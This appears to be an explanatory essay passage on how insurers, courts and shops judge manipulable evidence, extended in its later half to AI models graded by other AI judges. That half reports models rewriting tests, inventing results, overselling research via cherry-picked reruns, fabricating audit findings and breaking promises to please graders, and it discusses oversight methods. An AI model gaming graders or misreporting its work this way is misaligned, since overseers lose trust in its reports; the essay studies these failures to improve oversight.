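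When participants saw a video, the denial mostly failed. The exception was a 2022 experiment, where the politician also blamed opponents and support rose by 0.14 standard deviations. All five experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a larger effect with genuine video. In an online experiment in early 2024, 182 people watched a clip of an American politician slurring a speech, then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

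However, apologising means admitting the offence, and no group saw the politician stay silent, so the experiment can't show that lying works better than saying nothing. Doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

In a 2023 mock trial, however, jurors who saw a real video of an airstrike generally accepted footage filmed by ordinary people as authentic, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*. Nobody appears to have measured how often people succeed in dismissing real evidence as fake in insurance or refund disputes, where the person deciding has no political loyalties but may have little time.

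A denial can also succeed without convincing anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about war crimes trials, argues that such a challenge can have procedural value even if the judges reject it. In a small claim, it may decide the outcome. If the van driver's objection means the owner of the dented car needs a $500 forensic report to recover $900, she may well give up.

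### What a stricter rule costs the deserving

A threshold that allows for exaggeration imposes a different burden. In the earlier severity example, damage of 6 or more out of 10 deserved payment. A threshold of 8 produced no mistakes, but half the deserving claimants had to exaggerate to be paid. Any of them who report honestly get nothing, and exaggerating could lead to their claims being rejected for fraud.

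Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, propose a measure of this cost:

social burden = the average, over everyone who deserves a yes, of the least it would cost them to get one

With a payment of $1,000 and a cost of $500 per point of exaggeration, the insurer's choices look like this:

| Threshold | Claims decided wrongly | Deserving claimants who must exaggerate | Social burden |
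|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0% | $0 |
| 7 | 10% | 25% | $62.50 |
| 8 | 0% | 50% | $250 |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 removes as many mistakes as raising it from 6 to 7, but adds three times as much to the burden.

Milli and colleagues assume that looking less deserving takes no effort and that looking more deserving takes more effort the bigger the change. They prove that any rule that improves on the one that ignores manipulation also increases the social burden. They therefore suggest that many institutions should choose something between ignoring manipulation and maximising accuracy. An aid organisation after a disaster, for example, can't afford to waste money on people who don't need help, but those who do may find it very hard to produce better evidence. An institution could also start with a lenient rule and tighten it gradually as people learn to exploit it.

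The proof assumes that the available evidence and the difficulty of manipulating it are fixed. An insurer that gets an invoice directly from the garage makes the invoice harder to manipulate, so the insurer may be able to make fewer mistakes without asking more of honest claimants.

### Unequal burdens

The same rule can be harder on some honest people than on others. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Errors may suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful applicant writing in a second language will make them too. An AI that reads claimants' accounts of an accident could misjudge people writing in a second language in the same way.

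Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 real American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against manipulation therefore widens the gap between what creditworthy people in the two groups must do to get a loan. The researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score.

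*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies groups that differ in how easily they can manipulate their evidence. Suppose exaggerating costs half the claimants in the severity example $500 per point and the other half $1,000. At a threshold of 8, the insurer refuses deserving people in the second group whose damage is between 6 and 7. At 7, it pays undeserving people in the first group whose damage is between 5 and 6. At any threshold in between, it makes some of both mistakes. In each case it gets 5% of claims wrong, and every mistake favours the group that can exaggerate more easily. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern arises whenever one group's costs are higher and the assessor must apply one rule to everybody.

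Subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave it worse off. Suppose the insurer has set the threshold at 7 because it would rather overpay than refuse deserving people. It then covers half of the second group's costs, so that everyone pays $500 per point. It can now raise the threshold to 8 and make no mistakes. But a claimant in the second group with damage of 6.5, who used to spend $500 to reach 7, must now spend $750 to reach 8. One with damage of 7, who used to spend nothing, must now spend $500. The first group is worse off too, so only the insurer gains from the subsidy.

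Hu and colleagues show that such cases exist, but not that they are typical. They add that in many of these cases, everyone would have preferred that nobody could manipulate the evidence. This is an argument for spending the money on inspections or independent records instead.

Secrecy can add to the burden. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) considers people who prepare for the standard they expect, discover that a different one applies to them and have to adjust again. Adjusting twice never takes less effort than preparing for the right standard from the start, and it usually takes more. For an honest claimant, it might mean a second round of photos or another visit to a garage.

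### Who has to prove what?

In American and English insurance disputes, the claimant generally has to prove that she suffered a loss the policy covers. An insurer that alleges fraud has to prove it, and under many policies it must show that the lie was deliberate.

When a detector flags a claimant's photo, the insurer can refuse the claim in two ways. It can accuse her of fraud and take on the burden of proof, or it can say that her evidence doesn't establish the loss. The second is easier for the insurer and sounds kinder, but it leaves an honest claimant with no specific accusation to answer, and she may not find out that her photo was flagged.

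A flag alone should not be enough to prove fraud. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, and only 38% of the flagged claims are false, based on the figures at the start of this section. The flag is a good reason to look for more evidence, such as a date that contradicts the claimant's story.

### Reasons and appeals

Many American states require insurers to give a prompt and reasonable explanation when they deny a claim. An explanation is useful if the claimant can answer it. If the insurer says that her photo is dated before her policy began, she can show that the clock on her phone was wrong, but she can do little if it says that a program scored her photo at 0.93.

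Cheats also learn from specific reasons what to change next time. An insurer can limit this by explaining what is wrong with the evidence without revealing the threshold or every check it ran. It can also let the claimant respond with something harder to fake, such as an inspection of the car. The person who hears the appeal should not just run the same model again, because the model may repeat its mistake.

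Even a perfect appeal process helps only the people who use it. If a fifth of the 2,940 honest claimants who were refused automatically appealed and won, the other 2,352 would still go unpaid. An insurer that counted only successful appeals as mistakes would calculate a false rejection rate of 0.6%, when the true rate was 3%.

### Rules for AI in insurance and arbitration

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. About half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. The bulletin states that existing laws on unfair practices apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. It also calls for insurers to have a written programme for managing AI that covers claims, fraud detection and systems bought from other companies. It sets no limit on how many honest claims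 a system may flag.

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In insurance, the high-risk uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a program that assesses car claims would probably not be covered. AI that helps decide arbitration cases can be high-risk, because the Act treats it much like AI that assists judges. For most kinds of high-risk system, people significantly affected by a decision based on the system have a right to an explanation of the AI's role. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

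The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may matter more to the driver with the dented door. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company makes such a decision under a contract, the customer can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to review it. It is doubtful whether refusing a refund of a few euros has a significant enough effect.

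### Proposed American rules of evidence

Rule 707, one of two draft rules on AI evidence for American federal courts, covers machine output, such as a detector's result for a photo. According to the text quoted by Law360, a party that offered such output without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. An insurer might then have to show in court that its detector works on the kind of photo in dispute.

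Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) quotes a draft of Rule 901(c), which covers fabricated evidence. Under the draft, the party challenging an item must first show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had altered or fabricated it. Only then must the other party show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Requiring the challenger to go first limits the liar's dividend, because the van driver could not force the owner of the dented car to authenticate her footage just by mentioning deepfakes.

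Some lawyers doubt that courts need a higher standard for video evidence. *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom*, an article in a Boston University law journal, argues that courts have long dealt with forgery under the existing rules and that a higher standard would do more harm than good.

Neither rule is close to taking effect. Rule 707 was open for public comment until February 2026, and critics called it too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised it and chose to study it further alongside deepfakes. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three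 years.

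## What follows for AI systems that oversee other AI systems?

AI developers who use one AI model to judge another's work face a problem similar to that of insurers, shops and courts judging evidence from people. Many models learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another AI model, because people are too slow and expensive to read millions of attempts.

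Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug in a billing program. The model submits new code, a list of tests the code passed, and a short report that the bug is gone. An AI judge reads all three and approves or rejects the work.

| Insurance claim | Model under an AI judge |
|---|---|
| The driver | The model |
| Her photos and note | The code, test results and report |
| The assessor | The AI judge |
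| What happened to the door | Whether the bug is gone |
| The $900 payment | Reward in training, or acceptance of the work in use |
| An inspection of the car | An expert review or a fresh run of the program |
| The cost of faking evidence | How hard it is for training to find work that only looks good |
| The penalty for fraud | A negative score, retraining or withdrawal of the model |

The model can also mislead the judge in the same ways as other parties who submit evidence. It can invent a test result, alter the tests so that faulty code passes, or leave failed runs out of its report. It can also stage a success by writing code that works only on the cases the judge is likely to try.

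### How a model differs from a claimant

A model in training makes so many attempts that some tricks will turn up by chance, whereas a driver files only a few insurance claims in her life and has to think of a trick before she can use it. If one in 100,000 of the model's attempts contains a certain kind of misleading report, ten million attempts will contain about 100. Each time the judge approves one, training makes that kind of report more common.

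Fines are harder to reproduce in training. The threat of a fine can stop a driver from ever trying to cheat, but a negative score has no effect until the model has made a false report in training and a check has exposed it. A developer can still remove the average gain from lying by giving exposed false reports a negative score. If a false report that passes scores 1, an honest admission of failure scores 0, and an exposed false report scores −4, exposing 20% of false reports is enough.

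A model may also learn the wrong thing from the negative score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training against bad behaviour might only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings.

Unlike insurers, developers can instead reward honest admissions of failure. If an admission scored 0.5, exposing half of the false reports would remove the gain from lying without any negative scores. But if the reward were set too high, a model with a 40% chance of solving a task would score more on average by giving up immediately.

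The overseer can also learn the truth much more easily than an insurer can. It can rerun the submitted code on a clean computer, whereas an insurer can't rerun a collision. It decides what the model sees, so it can keep some tests hidden. It can also monitor the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 4.8, that such a monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

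### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety company Apollo Research, tested AI models in a way that no insurer could test drivers. Roughly, they led copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about its grader, then compared how the copies behaved. The aim was to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developer behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

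Writing the grader's preference into the prompt doesn't work well either, since a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer that makes it look good. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They trained two copies of each model on about 9,200 invented documents per copy, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated:

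grader gap = share of programs with double quotes when the grader prefers them − the same share when the leadership prefers them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two parties' preferences must conflict, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties would agree with it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that it believed European law required, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law.

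To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was mostly right, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader.

The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership, so later checkpoints hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general.

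The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty because quotation marks are harmless. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while the leadership wanted honesty. The documents for the other said the opposite. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with about 300 trials per figure.

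| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had trained on any documents, so learning that the grader wanted finished tasks didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep most of its promises, much as a driver might describe her dent accurately because she expects an inspector. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

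Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to solve coding tasks and that had learned to pass by rewriting the tests. This training had raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other when the models chose between two coding styles. The invented documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the training had apparently taught the models more than that specific behaviour.

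The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and these checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), applied the method to the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from how the developers trained o3 and Olmo 3, or from the documents. Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

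### Pleasing a judge without meaning to deceive

Misleading reports can become common even if the model has no plan to mislead and no concept of a judge. Suppose 1% of a model's reports overstate its results, and the judge approves 60% of these but only 50% of accurate ones. If each round of training scales each kind's share in proportion to its approval rate, reports that overstate results will make up 6% of the total after 10 rounds, 49% after 25 and 94% after 40. Real training algorithms are more complicated than this.

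*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a related effect in a very simple simulated model. The researchers rewarded only one hidden quality of the model's actions. An unrewarded trait still spread if it tended to accompany that quality, and became rarer if it tended to accompany poor actions. The Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success, closely tracked these changes. A trait that appeared in none of the actions could not spread, even if it would have correlated strongly with reward.

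A model may overstate a report for several reasons. It may have a habit that judges happened to approve of, it may represent the judge and treat approval as a goal, or it may seek approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. The test by Højmark and colleagues can reveal that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, which wouldn't be true of a mere habit. But they say the test can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to serve another goal.

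Whether a model seeks approval out of habit or to protect another goal matters little to a judge deciding whether to accept one report, just as an insurer can refuse to pay a claim based on a false photo without knowing why the photo is false. But it matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do without a judge. A model acting out of habit would probably keep seeking approval, while one protecting another goal would have no reason to.

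Models do sometimes describe deception openly in their written reasoning. In one transcript from the promise experiment, the late checkpoint writes "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" in its reasoning and then breaks the promise. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is. The transcript is evidence that the model represented its action as deceptive, but not that it had a lasting aim of its own.

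Researchers have begun to study which kinds of training favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because pleasing the grader helps on every task while a narrow trick helps on only a few. If this is right, adding more kinds of task won't necessarily solve the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

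### Research reports that oversold their results

Models can also mislead an overseer with statements that are mostly true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

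On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure was 15% after adjusting for that and excluding improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than these. They had rerun nearly identical experiments, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5's included the phrase "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up said nothing about the reruns, and Fable 5's gave them only a brief mention.

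Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye consider this misleading rather than directly untrue, which makes it similar to the driver's photograph that shows a real dent but leaves out the rust. They also say it is unclear how far the inflated scores came from intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

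Newer models did better but didn't disclose more. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, which was probably in its training data, and its write-up didn't mention the source.

An AI judge that read only the write-ups would have had little chance of noticing any of this. The record of every experiment would have shown the reruns, and one fresh run of the final method would have removed most of the benefit of picking the luckiest result.

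### When the auditor also earns rewards

Developers also use AI models as auditors that question other models and look for dangerous behaviour. An auditor trained with rewards becomes a claimant itself, because it submits findings for someone else to judge.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to find hidden behaviours in other models. They tried one reward based on how concerning the findings were and another based on whether the auditor had found a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had the opposite bias because their clients paid them to find nothing.

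Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, a method that proved harder to exploit. They also devoted half of the training to models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. An insurer would include honest claims in its tests for the same reason. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

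### Debate

In a setup researchers call consultancy, a single AI model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. The judge hears only one side, as an insurance assessor does with a claim. In debate, which Irving and others proposed for AI oversight in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. Each model then has a reason to present whatever the other has left out, as each party does in arbitration.

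*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Two features of the early experiments may have exaggerated debate's advantage. In some, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, and the advantage shrank when the judge could read it too. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence rather than from better reasoning by the judge. Forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen also makes consultancy look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

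*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both features. A strong model proposed an answer to a problem, and a critic, the same type of model, decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose solutions a program could check.

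The comparison of debate with consultancy used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
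| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The improvements in the top three rows are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The changes in the other two rows could easily be noise. Where debate helped, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. If 400 of 1,000 answers were wrong, judges would approve 29 to 40 fewer of them.

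Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of the five pairs of critic and judge they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often once the critic had spoken, summarising the objection instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable.

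Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of the benefit at a lower cost, so a developer may not need a debate in the usual sense.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reaches a less encouraging conclusion about AI judges, based on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with models. It compares judges' beliefs before and after a debate, rather than comparing debate with consultancy. In one set of runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both papers suggest that developers should test the judge they intend to use.

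The theory of debate is more ambitious. Elasky and colleagues describe a design by Brown-Cohen and others in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. Such a debate would make the truth easier to defend than a lie. However, a debater can still make an obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate. A newer design aims to reduce this risk. The proofs for these designs apply to formal versions of debate, and the experiments above tested something much simpler.

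### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. In a common version, the prover must sometimes write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and sometimes wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier trains on both and learns to tell them apart. Training therefore tests the verifier adaptively, since the prover keeps searching for mistakes the current verifier still makes.

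Prover-verifier games are meant to make correct solutions easier to check, for people as well as for the verifier. Elasky and colleagues point out that these games reward clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. A model can also lose accuracy when it has to both solve a problem and make the solution easy to check, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, which produces the solution and receives no further training, and a translator, which learns to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The game rewards the translator for being faithful to the solver, so a wrong solution should remain visibly wrong after translation. In the experiments, solutions became easier to follow and the system did not become less accurate.

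The researchers judged the improvement in clarity only qualitatively and left tests with human readers to future work. They also acknowledged that the tax in the ordinary game might have another cause, because the prover could not reason before writing its proof. A faithful translator would help an overseer check a calculation, but it couldn't reveal experiments that the solver left out of its solution.

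### Which lessons carry over?

Random checks against the ground truth work almost the same way when an AI system oversees another AI system, and so does the calculation of how much a run of clean checks proves. During training, however, the result soon goes out of date because the model keeps changing in response to the judge, so the developer has to keep sampling throughout. The developer should also leave some checks out of the reward, or training may produce work that fools the checkers too.

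Independent evidence may be even more useful for overseeing AI systems than for insurance. An insurer has to ask a garage for its invoice, but a developer usually owns the computers the model uses and can record every experiment automatically. The judge can then compare the model's report with a record that the model didn't write and couldn't edit. The report can still contain hidden instructions to the judge, as some résumés and scientific papers do, so ordinary code should do as much of the comparison as possible.

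Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and models from different companies often make the same ones. A developer should measure how often its judges make the same mistakes, using work whose quality it already knows. According to the debate results, a second model helps only if it is better than the judge at finding errors and the judge checks what it reports.

Other parts of the comparison are only analogies. The formulas for thresholds and audit rates need a manipulation cost, which researchers in Nairobi could measure in money. For a model, the nearest equivalent is how quickly it learns a trick in training, which depends on the model, the training method and the other training tasks. A developer could estimate this speed for a harmless habit, such as writing longer reports, by rewarding the habit and recording how fast it spreads. That estimate might not predict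 how fast a model would learn to hide failed experiments.

False rejection also does a different kind of harm when the judge oversees an AI system, because rejecting a correct program doesn't wrong the program the way refusing to pay an honest driver wrongs the driver. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer does more harm in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Their argument is less convincing for reports of failure. If a model honestly reports that its method didn't work and the judge scores this below an inflated success, training will make honest reports rarer.
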